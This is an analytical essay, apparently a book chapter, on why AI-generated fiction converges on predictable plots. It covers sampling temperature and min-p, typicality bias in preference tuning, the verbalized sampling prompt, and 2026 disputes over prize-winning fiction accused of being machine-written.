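In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story's opening and sampled 100 continuations, none of which resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery appeared in 16. Each continuation is reasonable, and a reader who saw only one might think the bakery was a good detail.

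To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided stories into short segments. For each segment, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story, and GPT-4 checked how many contained the segment's development. The score is a weighted average of −log(share of continuations that contain the development). A development that appears in half the continuations scores 0.7, and one that appears in only one of the 20 scores 3.0.

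They applied this to 100 stories, half from r/WritingPrompts and half based on summaries of television episodes. The human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. This comparison favours people, since a model's own stories are bound to be fairly predictable to it. But Llama's stories were almost as predictable to GPT-4 as to Llama. Switching from Llama to GPT-4 raised their scores by only 0.6 on the television plots and 1.6 on the writing prompts, whereas human stories scored more than 6 points above Llama's. The bias can't explain why Llama's stories were so predictable to GPT-4, because the two models come from different companies.

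Both models are now old. *StoryScope* tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on stories of about 5,000 words. Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories, used Gemini to infer a prompt from each, and gave the prompts to models from five companies. They used software to answer 304 questions about how each story was told.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
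| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

People also used more flashbacks and jumps in time. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human stories from machine ones. Editing clichés and purple passages out of 278 Gemini stories hardly affected its performance.

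Some of this tidiness may come from the prompts. A prompt reconstructed from a finished story keeps the main idea but drops most of the subplots, so a model that follows it closely will write a story with fewer of them than the original. The prompts on r/WritingPrompts don't have this problem, because the human writers worked from them too. The prompts seem less likely to explain the moralising.

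*StoryScope* describes human fiction as occupying a separate region, instead of a wider version of the models' region, which seems to contradict the idea of a story in the middle. Its own measurements suggest otherwise. The centre of the human stories is 6.6 units from the models' centres on average. But human stories lie an average of 33.2 units from their own centre and a model's stories 27.4 units from theirs, so the gap between the centres is small compared with the scatter. If the stories scatter independently, the typical distances are roughly:

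- between two human stories, √(33.2² + 33.2²) ≈ 47
- between a human story and a model's, √(33.2² + 27.4² + 6.6²) ≈ 44
- between stories by two different models, √(27.4² + 27.4² + 4.3²) ≈ 39

The 4.3 is the average distance between the centres of two models. This rough calculation ignores the shared prompts, but it puts the distances in the same order as the triplets did. A human story is, on average, slightly closer to a model's story than to another person's.

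The models' stories still differ in recognizable ways. A classifier choosing among six possible authors (five models and "human") scored 68.4, where guessing would score about 17. GPT used gossip as a plot device especially often, and events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any other author's. Kimi's stories had the fewest distinctive features, and the classifier confused them mostly with Gemini's and DeepSeek's.

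*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked only at protagonists, using eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple, transparent or opaque, and changing or static. It compared 200 human stories from another Reddit forum with 4,400 by older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama. On seven of the eight pairs, most human stories and most machine stories fell on the same side. The exception was closure. Most models' protagonists had their stories fully resolved, while most human writers left something open. Larger models produced much the same kinds of protagonist as smaller ones.

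This is only a tendency. Only 3% of prompts produced the same verdict on closure every time the models answered them, and the experts who labelled the test stories agreed only moderately. But *CASPER* and *StoryScope* used different stories, models and questions, and both found that models tend to resolve their stories. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Rettberg and Wigers collected 11,800 stories from one model with one prompt. Somebody in a small town usually settled a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event, whatever country the story was meant for.

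### Asking for something different

The obvious remedy is to show the model what it has already written and ask for something else. Thennal and Hatzel went further. They had the models in each group take turns, showed each one every earlier story written to that prompt, including those by the other models, and asked it to make the next story as different from them as possible.

Self-similarity fell, but in most cases a model's stories were still closer to one another than to other models' stories. Stories from different models also remained much closer to one another than to the human stories. GPT-5.2's stories were especially likely to win regardless of the reference, so the remedy may work differently for each model.

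The judge in this test was a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's choices. It agreed with people 77% of the time and was the weakest of the automatic methods. Because it was trained on stories written in the ordinary way, it may be less reliable on stories written to be different. Even so, the result resembles what happened when researchers banned common names and the models repeatedly used a few other names instead. Telling a model to avoid earlier stories rules out some plots but doesn't suggest others, so the model may use the next most obvious one.

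A prompt can also name what to vary. The one in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) lists genre, setting, tone, narrator, premise, emotional resolution, imagery and main character. Another kind, covered in the next section, asks for several answers with their probabilities. So if one blunt instruction fails, that doesn't show that prompts are useless. *The AI Fiction Paradox* reports early findings from AI-written novels that one model's fiction changed markedly with the prompts, the workflow and the means of access.

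### What temperature can change

Thennal and Hatzel also varied the temperature, but only for the three small Olmo checkpoints. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the SFT checkpoint's self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while that of the two preference-tuned checkpoints barely changed. Even at 1.0, the SFT checkpoint's stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another model's.

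The formula for temperature explains most of this difference. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose there are only three possible next words. One model strongly favours one of them, and another spreads its probability more evenly:

| | At T = 0.2 | At T = 1 | At T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 |
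| Spread out | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 |

The concentrated row at 1.5 is calculated by raising each probability to the power 2/3, which gives 0.980, 0.074 and 0.046, and dividing by their sum, 1.10. As the temperature rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the chance of a less favoured word rises from almost nothing to 3% for the concentrated model, and from 8% to 50% for the other. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probabilities, so the same change in temperature has much less effect on a preference-tuned model. At 0.2 almost any model will produce nearly the same story twice, so the SFT checkpoint's 99.2% is unsurprising.

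A higher temperature would produce more unusual words. It doesn't follow that it would produce an unusual plot. Take Kafka's policeman. At most points in GPT-4's version, the alternatives to the likeliest word mean almost the same thing: he smiles, grins or nods, and points down the street, the road or the avenue. A story could take the less likely word at every one of these points and still send the man to the second left. The plot changes only if the policeman starts to say something else, and the words that follow have to carry it through. If a stray word does slip in, the model treats it as part of the story and continues in the most plausible way, which usually leads back to the directions. (Random tokens inserted into a text had a similarly brief effect in the experiment described in the previous section.)

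Xu and colleagues found some direct evidence that wording and plot vary separately. When they had Llama paraphrase ten human stories without changing what happened, a standard measure of how surprising the words were fell by 15%, while the score for unusual plot developments fell by only 4%.

If the word that begins Kafka's ending has one chance in a thousand, a temperature of 1.5 raises its weight tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. But every other word with the same chance gets the same increase, throughout the story, and very few of them lead to an ending like Kafka's.

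### What goes wrong at high temperatures

A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which are wrong at any given point and have a tiny probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls these tokens the "unreliable tail". Each one is rarely chosen, but together they come up often enough to spoil a text, and one odd token makes the next more likely to be odd. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued a news report about talking unicorns by sampling from all its tokens, it wrote that the creatures say "Lunch, marge."

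That was at a temperature of 1, and the tail grows very quickly at higher temperatures. Suppose sensible tokens have 99% of the probability, almost all of it on one word, and 50,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. Each of the others has a probability of 0.0000002, which becomes a weight of about 0.000034 at a temperature of 1.5. Their combined weight is about 1.7, compared with 0.99 for the sensible word, so the tail's share rises from 1% to 63%. The effect is smaller in a real model, where the tail is uneven, but it explains why a temperature that looks modest in a three-word example can turn a story into gibberish.

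In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested one model on one storytelling prompt. Higher temperatures went with slightly more novelty and moderately more incoherence, and they largely rejected the idea that temperature controls creativity.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling to exclude the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens. It keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. This helps prevent nonsense, but because it can only remove options, it can't add variety to a model whose probabilities are already concentrated. Thennal and Hatzel tried top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0 and found no consistent effect on how similar the stories were.

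Top-p also works badly at high temperatures, because a flattened tail can fit within the permitted share. Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, tries to avoid this by comparing every token with the likeliest one:

keep a token if its probability ≥ base × (probability of the likeliest token)

The base is usually 0.05 to 0.1. When the model is sure of the next word, few others qualify, and when it is unsure, many do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows, which result from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something:

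| Next word | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 3 with min-p | T = 3 with top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.3% | 34.4% | 80.9% | 38.2% |
| sunlight | 1.3% | 8.1% | 19.1% | 9.0% |
| water | 0.1% | 3.4% | removed | 3.8% |
| moisture | 0.05% | 2.7% | removed | 3.0% |

With a base of 0.1, the threshold at a temperature of 3 is 3.44%, which just excludes "water". Min-p keeps the sentence sensible, largely by reversing the effect of the high temperature. In a line of fantasy fiction beginning "The battle that ensued", where the model was less certain, min-p kept a wider choice of words.

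Nguyen and colleagues reported that people rated stories sampled with min-p higher for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, all for plain sampling without a cut-off. With these scores included, min-p was clearly better in only one of 12 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. In their written comments, more raters preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

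Nguyen's team then ran another study with complete stories. Min-p beat the other methods only in some high-temperature conditions, where it scored lower than it did at more moderate settings. Both sides may therefore be partly right. Min-p does slow the decline in quality as temperature rises. On school mathematics problems, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut a model's accuracy from 28% to under 1% with top-p, but only from 31% to 18% with min-p. But Schaeffer and colleagues found no advantage in using such high temperatures for someone who wants good and varied stories.

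A more sophisticated cut-off for unlikely tokens may not help much either. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a wide range of possible next tokens in a story that a Qwen model was partway through writing. After each one, they let the model finish in the most likely way and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Acceptable tokens appeared far down the probability ranking, mixed in with unacceptable ones, so any rule that keeps only the top of the ranking must either exclude some acceptable tokens or admit some unacceptable ones.

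These losses multiply. If a strict cut-off removes a fifth of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 points, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found similar problems in 14 models, and larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. Their definition of diversity treats every acceptable answer as equally desirable. That suits a request for a random city (GPT-5.5 kept suggesting Valparaíso) better than a request for a story, but the argument about cut-offs doesn't depend on this definition.

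### Choosing among drafts

Sampling settings change words more easily than plots, so another option is to generate many passages and choose among them by plot. Xu and colleagues tried this with one story. GPT-4 wrote 100 versions of each segment, and a program kept the one with the most unusual development before moving on to the next. This took about 2,000 times as many model calls as writing the story in one go.

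They thought the result was more interesting, and its score rose by 5.3 points. It was as original as human stories when measured against 20 alternative continuations. But 20 continuations are too few to distinguish a development the model would produce once in 50 attempts from one it would never produce. When Xu and colleagues used 100 continuations instead, the selected story scored 3.8, and the human story written to the same prompt scored 10.2.

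*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) moves the selection into training. Its method first trains a tuned model on more creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for groups of stories that differ from one another. A reward for one good story can't encourage this variety, because the model could get the reward by writing the same story every time.

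## Raters' taste for familiar text, and a prompt designed to get round it

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, try to explain why language models keep returning to the usual plot. They argue that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, and that preference tuning turns this mild preference into a strong habit. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all giving the same joke when asked for one about coffee. Their remedy is to ask a model for several answers at once, each with its probability, which takes less computation than generating a hundred drafts and selecting the oddest.

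### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things better, and that easy-to-read text seems truer and better to them. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar tendency, which they call typicality bias, in the ratings that developers use to tune models. Raters have this bias if they prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers.

Zhang and colleagues draw their main evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had the same correctness score. To measure how familiar an answer was, they used a base model to assign each token a probability, then averaged the logarithms of those probabilities. Text that resembles a lot of what people write gets a high average.

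They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two things:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

For these pairs, the difference in reward was the difference in familiarity multiplied by a weight, α, which would be zero if raters didn't care about familiarity. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival therefore had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

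The effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to say whether it is a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, and a rater would be right to prefer it. Length could also matter, because the later words of a long answer have more context and are often easier to predict. Raters who like long answers might therefore seem to like familiar ones.

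Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and checked them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This test didn't control for quality, so it adds little to the case for a bias. But it does show that the pattern extends beyond HelpSteer and beyond human raters, since GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback. That matters for models like Olmo 3, whose preference data came mostly from other models.

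None of these tests looked at fiction separately. Someone who wants a clear answer about mortgages may want a story to surprise them, so the weight for fiction could be smaller than 0.57, or even negative among experienced readers.

### How a mild taste could become a strong habit

The argument that this taste leads to mode collapse has four steps. Here p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and q(y) is the probability of y after tuning.

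First, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward has two parts:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log p(y)

The second step writes out the divergence in the quantity that RLHF maximises:

average reward − β × KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y))

The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. For each answer, the logarithm measures how much more often the tuned model writes it than the base model did. The sum averages this over the tuned model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

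Third comes the best possible q. Suppose training shifts a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such shift can help, so the quantity reward(y) − β × log(q(y)/p(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(reward(y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Finally, putting the two-part reward into this formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × e^(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

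If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, tuning shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

Take three equally good openings for the story about the ferryman: a sunrise, a quarrel over the fare, and a list of everyone who has drowned in the river. Suppose the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, γ is 6.7. Raising the three probabilities to that power gives 0.00962, 0.00031 and 0.00002, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column:

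| Opening | Base model | β = 1 (γ = 1.57) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunrise | 50% | 59.3% | 96.6% |
| Quarrel | 30% | 26.6% | 3.2% |
| The drowned | 20% | 14.1% | 0.2% |

A user would now have to ask about 500 times to see the list of the drowned once, although raters thought it exactly as good as the sunrise. The effect is like lowering the temperature to about 0.15, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the weights.

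### What the formula assumes

The example depends on the three openings being exactly equal in quality, and a slight advantage in quality would cancel the bias. To keep its original odds against the sunrise, the quarrel would need an advantage of 0.57 × log(0.5/0.3), or 0.29. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose an opening with that advantage over an equally familiar one 57% of the time.

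Real training also stops short of the optimum. It usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, so the power γ applies to whatever variety remains after SFT. Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can be much less than the base model's. They measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, at successive stages of training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before any training on preferences, though DPO then roughly halved what was left.

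A more serious problem is that the measured weight doesn't fit the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For answers that are n tokens long, the average is the sum divided by n, so the exponent should be

γ = 1 + α/(nβ)

This is still 6.7 for an opening of a single token. For openings of 20 tokens it is only 1.29, which would leave the three openings at about 55%, 28% and 17%, close to where they began. For a story of 300 tokens it is 1.02, which is almost no sharpening.

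The bias could still have a large effect on style. Raters favour an answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival by odds of 1.42 to 1. At a β of 0.1, training raises that figure to the tenth power, which multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer over its rival by about 33. This would push a model hard towards prose whose words are predictable on average, but it would do little to favour one story over others that are equally predictable. Typicality bias is therefore a better explanation for a bland style than for a particular plot.

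It also doesn't explain the names well. The formula predicts that a tuned model will settle on whatever its base model already favoured. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the ordinary prompt asks for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three stories it produced, a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Olmo very probably picked up that name in post-training, so the name is unlikely to be a base model's favourite.

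### Narrowing without biased raters

Preference tuning can also narrow a model's output when raters have no special taste for the familiar. Suppose 60% of raters prefer story A to story B, and the base model writes both equally often. The raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 imply a reward difference of log 1.5. At a β of 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The tuned model then writes A 98% of the time and B only 2% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer B.

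*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this sort of effect to the KL-regularised objective and calls the extreme case "preference collapse". *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the same point, that when β is low, small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. It also describes a feedback loop in training. Once a model shifts slightly towards a well-rewarded kind of answer, it produces more answers of that kind, which are then reinforced further. The KL penalty can act only on answers that the model still produces.

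The KL penalty averages over the tuned model's own answers, so dropping an answer altogether adds very little to it. A model that always began with the sunrise would have a divergence of log(1/0.5), or 0.69, and at a β of 0.1 the penalty would be only 0.07. Averaging over the base model's answers instead would make the penalty infinite, like the pretraining loss of a model that gives "salt" zero probability. Training on rewards doesn't use that version because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, it would need samples from the ideal distribution, which nobody can draw directly.

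Other work treats the penalty as protection against losing variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without the penalty, and that including it preserved some of the base model's range but lowered accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty no answer's probability can reach zero, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. That conclusion depends on a generous definition, under which a model that gives the list of the drowned a probability of 0.2% has not collapsed.

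How well the penalty protects variety depends on its strength and the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a penalty strength (β) of 0.3. On one task, the model kept all its original variety and still performed well. On another, it found a correct answer within eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a rival method.

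A model can lose variety even when the reward scores all valid outputs equally. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used toy models that choose each word based only on the previous one, and a reward that only separated valid sequences from invalid ones. In theory, the models should have kept the valid sequences in the same proportions as before training, but models this simple couldn't do that without also producing many invalid ones. When the reward was weighted heavily, all eight models came to write almost only valid sequences and lost nearly all their variety.

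These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, who say in one place that typicality bias makes the algorithmic causes worse. Elsewhere they call it the more fundamental cause, because it would narrow a model even if the reward model and the training were perfect. Their formula does imply this, but the 60–40 example also follows from the formula and needs no bias towards the familiar. A low β amplifies every difference in reward, and familiarity is only one source of those differences. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much it contributes. Someone could do so by tuning the same model twice, once on ordinary preference pairs and once on pairs chosen so that the more familiar answer wins only half the time.

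### Five stories and their probabilities

The remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user instructs the model to reply to each request with five answers sampled at random from the full distribution, and to give each answer a numerical probability. In another version, the user asks for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The user then adds an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear.

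Zhang and colleagues justify this by comparing the most likely reply to three kinds of request. When someone asks for one joke, the most likely reply is the most typical joke. When someone asks for five jokes, which is a list prompt, it is a typical list, which has to contain five different jokes. If the request also asks for probabilities, it is a typical description of the whole range, with common jokes marked as common and rare ones as rare. Even a model that always gave its most likely reply would therefore show some variety in response to the second and third requests. The abstract of the version of *Verbalized Sampling* at ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt relieves the pressure to produce one "typical" answer.

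They offer a proof that such a reply can reproduce the base model's probabilities. The proof assumes that the model writes down the right numbers, so it shows that the format can hold the information but not that the model has it.

For a simple question, the probabilities a model stated were close to the frequencies in web text. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states and compared the results with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the states with probabilities, the KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.12. It was 0.44 for a plain list with every state counted equally, and 16.2 when the model was asked for one state 500 times, because it kept naming the same few. But a model could infer that people write about California more than Delaware without any access to its own pretraining.

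Stories are different, because nobody can list them all and any particular one is extremely unlikely. If each word of a 200-word story had a one in ten chance, the whole story would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Every story a model could write has a probability far below 0.10, so the instruction to stay under that figure excludes none of them. In practice, the instruction seems to act as a request for less conventional stories. The variety of stories by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased as Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit from 1 to 0.001.

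### What the prompt did for stories

The creative tests covered poems, stories and jokes. For the stories, Zhang and colleagues took 100 opening lines from books and had each model write 30 continuations of each line, five per request when the prompt asked for several. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The diversity score was 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of stories, as measured by software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, graded the quality.

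They report that the method increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over asking directly. These are the story results averaged over the nine models in their detailed figures:

| Prompt | Diversity | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One story per request | 22.3% | 59.7 |
| One story, then "another" in the same chat | 26.0% | 60.3 |
| A list of five | 29.6% | 56.9 |
| Five with probabilities | 34.7% | 56.5 |
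| The same, with reasoning first | 38.2% | 57.4 |
| The same, with further sets in the same chat | 36.0% | 59.0 |

Asking for five stories with probabilities raised diversity by 12.4 points, and a plain list without probabilities accounts for 7.3 of those points. So more than half the improvement comes from having the model write several stories together, with the earlier ones available as it writes. All nine models scored higher with the probabilities than with the plain list. Quality fell by about three points with the basic version and by less than one with the version that continues in the same chat.

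Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more, but only their results for poems support this, not those for stories. With the basic prompt, story diversity rose by 10.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 10.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. It rose by 11.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.4 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the larger models lost less quality.

The paper's best-known claims for the method are easy to misread. One is that human evaluation scores improved by 25.7%. The raters were judging how different two texts were, on a scale from 1 to 4, and said nothing about which was better. The percentage also fits only the poems:

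| | One per request | List | With probabilities | Gain over one per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 26% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 12% |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 64% |

For stories, raters saw no real benefit from a plain list, which is the paper's best evidence that asking for probabilities matters. That evidence is thin, because it rests on 30 pairs of stories for each prompt, all written by DeepSeek R1, and a single rater judged most of them. The raters' judgments also conflict with the software's diversity scores, which were much higher for R1's plain lists than for its separate stories.

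The other claim, that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, comes from poems by Tulu 3. After DPO, the model's diversity score was about 30% with verbalized sampling and 10.8% with direct requests, compared with 45.4% for the base model. Two sets of poems can be equally diverse without sharing any subject or style, so the 66.8% figure doesn't show that the tuned model was writing the poems its base model would have written.

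### Is a list enough?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested the method against a blunter request, which told the model to list all the answers it could think of. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides the total by the best possible score for a set of that size. A repeated answer earns nothing, and a poor answer earns little. The open-ended part of the test used 92 questions, such as a request for a funny joke. With 50 answers per question, the coverage was:

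| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers you can think of | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| General instruction to give all responses | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| The same, with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities worsened the results of the simple request for both models and made almost no difference to those of the general instruction. Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling is at best about as good as their simple list, and they left it out of their main experiments.

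This is a fair test of whether the numbers help with short answers. It is weaker evidence about stories, because a model can list 50 joke titles in one reply but not 50 stories. Both models were old by 2026. The quality scores came from a reward model, which may itself prefer familiar text and so could give lower scores to a method that produced stranger answers. Skywork, the project behind the reward model, also produced one of the four datasets in which Zhang and colleagues found the preferred answers to be more probable than the rejected ones.

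Verbalized sampling also did poorly in a test on fiction. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) gave writing prompts to GPT-5 mini, a newer model than those in the original study. Verbalized sampling scored 4.7 for diversity and ordinary requests scored 5.0, a difference much smaller than the variation within either group. Quality was about the same. A method based on keywords scored 6.2 with slightly better quality, so the model was capable of more variety than either of the other methods produced.

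Lists also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that quality fell and became more erratic further down a long list, and that answers in a list were on average about a third as long as answers requested one at a time. Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect with poems, where asking for more at once increased variety but lowered quality. A writer who wants complete stories would probably do better asking for a few at a time than for dozens.

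Prompts still have a practical advantage over sampling settings. *Gacha Decoding* notes that the commercial models it tested don't let users change the temperature while the model is reasoning, so many people can only change the prompt. As with speculative naming, asking for alternatives seems to reach some of a model's unused range, but probably not all of it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some of the base model's original layers back into tuned models. This made their responses to factual questions with many right answers more varied, even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling.

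### A wider range of human voices

The stories in Zhang and colleagues' examples differ mainly in premise. When asked for a story beginning "He was still in the building", the ordinary prompt produced three stories about a detective hunting a suspect. Verbalized sampling produced one about a man staying late in a library during a storm, one about a man watching over a dangerous anomaly in a laboratory, and one about an old man wandering through his memories, with the building as a metaphor for his mind. It also replaced the stories about vanishing characters named Elara with stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a disc jockey who collapses at the turntables.

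The wider selection of stories is a real improvement for anyone who wants ideas, but the prose changes much less and stays in the default voice. The dying star fades "like a candle finally exhausting its wick" in a universe that used to hum, and a low hum also shakes the laboratory floor. A man searching an abandoned subway station is called Kaelen, a name that also kept turning up in the speculative naming experiment.

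A perfect version of the method wouldn't produce an alien voice either, because its target is the base model's distribution, which comes from human writing. If a tuned model recovered that distribution exactly, it would write the ferryman story as a thriller, a folk tale or a page of surrealism about as often as people would. All of these are human styles, and most would be ordinary. Raising probabilities to a power, or undoing that, only changes how often each answer appears.

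Asking for improbable text makes the output less ordinary, but not necessarily alien. A base model's rare answers include neglected human genres, experimental verse and dull rambling. Given this instruction, a tuned model seems to choose an unusual premise and then write it up competently. The last star has a lone observer in a small spacecraft, a familiar figure in science fiction.

The model writes the probabilities printed beside the stories as text, just as it writes the stories, so they don't pass the test of process. They might still look like a trace of the machine at work, much like the complex numbers that Yamamoto's robots attach to their feelings. But a story marked 0.08 had a real probability with well over a hundred zeros after the decimal point, and the 0.08 is closer to a writer's guess at how conventional the story will seem.

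## Two disputed publications, and what readers make of model prose

People who read for pleasure see one story, not thirty continuations of the same opening, and they usually don't know whether a model had any part in it. In 2026, critics alleged that a prize-winning short story and a bestselling crime novel relied heavily on AI, after judges or reviewers had already praised both works.

### A Caribbean winner in *Granta*

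The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction of 2,000 to 5,000 words. Each regional winner receives £2,500 and the overall winner receives £5,000, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. The 2026 prize drew 7,806 entries. According to The Free Press, readers and then five judges, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut these to 200, then 25, then five. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, from Trinidad and Tobago. The literary magazine Granta published the story on 12 May.

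The accusations began soon after the prize announced its winners. The writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi said parts of the story were typical of ChatGPT, Scroll.in reports. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies innovation and AI, posted that "it looks like a 100% AI generated story" had won. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reprints the post and describes how quickly the idea spread. Users of X also shared results from Pangram, a program that tries to detect machine-written text. According to QOSHE's *What do the Commonwealth Writers Prize AI allegations mean for prizes* (2026), the program classified the whole story as AI-generated.

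The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, and Granta at first said they had considered the allegations but had not reached a conclusion. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that perhaps nobody would ever know, according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*. The foundation has since said it is convinced that the winners didn't use AI, and it stands by its judges.

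The accusation remains unproved. Pangram's 100% is the share of the text it attributed to AI, not its certainty. The chance that a flagged story came from a model depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human stories and on how many stories of this kind come from models. Suppose models write 5% of winning stories and the detector catches 95% of those. If it also flags 0.1% of human stories, a flagged story has a 98% chance of being machine-written. That chance falls to 83% if the detector flags 1% of human stories, and to 53% if it flags 4.5%.

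Jenna Russel, a research scientist at Pangram, said that no stories from before 2025 appeared to be by AI. That is some evidence of a low error rate, but it comes from the company that makes the detector and can't settle the matter. If Pangram had checked 65 stories, five winners a year from 2012 to 2024, and flagged none, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 4.5%. Dated drafts would be better evidence for either side than another detector result.

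The stylistic objections add some evidence to a detector's result, because a detector and a human reader can make different mistakes. But models learned their lyrical style from human writers, so a human writer can have the same habits.

### The crime writer and the detector

The other dispute began with Jørn Lier Horst, a former police officer and one of Norway's bestselling novelists, who said he did use AI. His 2025 novel *Den siste saken* (*The Last Case*) is about his detective William Wisting. His agents' page for the book, Salomonsson Agency's *Den siste saken*, quotes a reviewer who thought each of his crime novels was better than the one before. The English e-book came out on 5 November 2026, according to Penguin Australia (2026).

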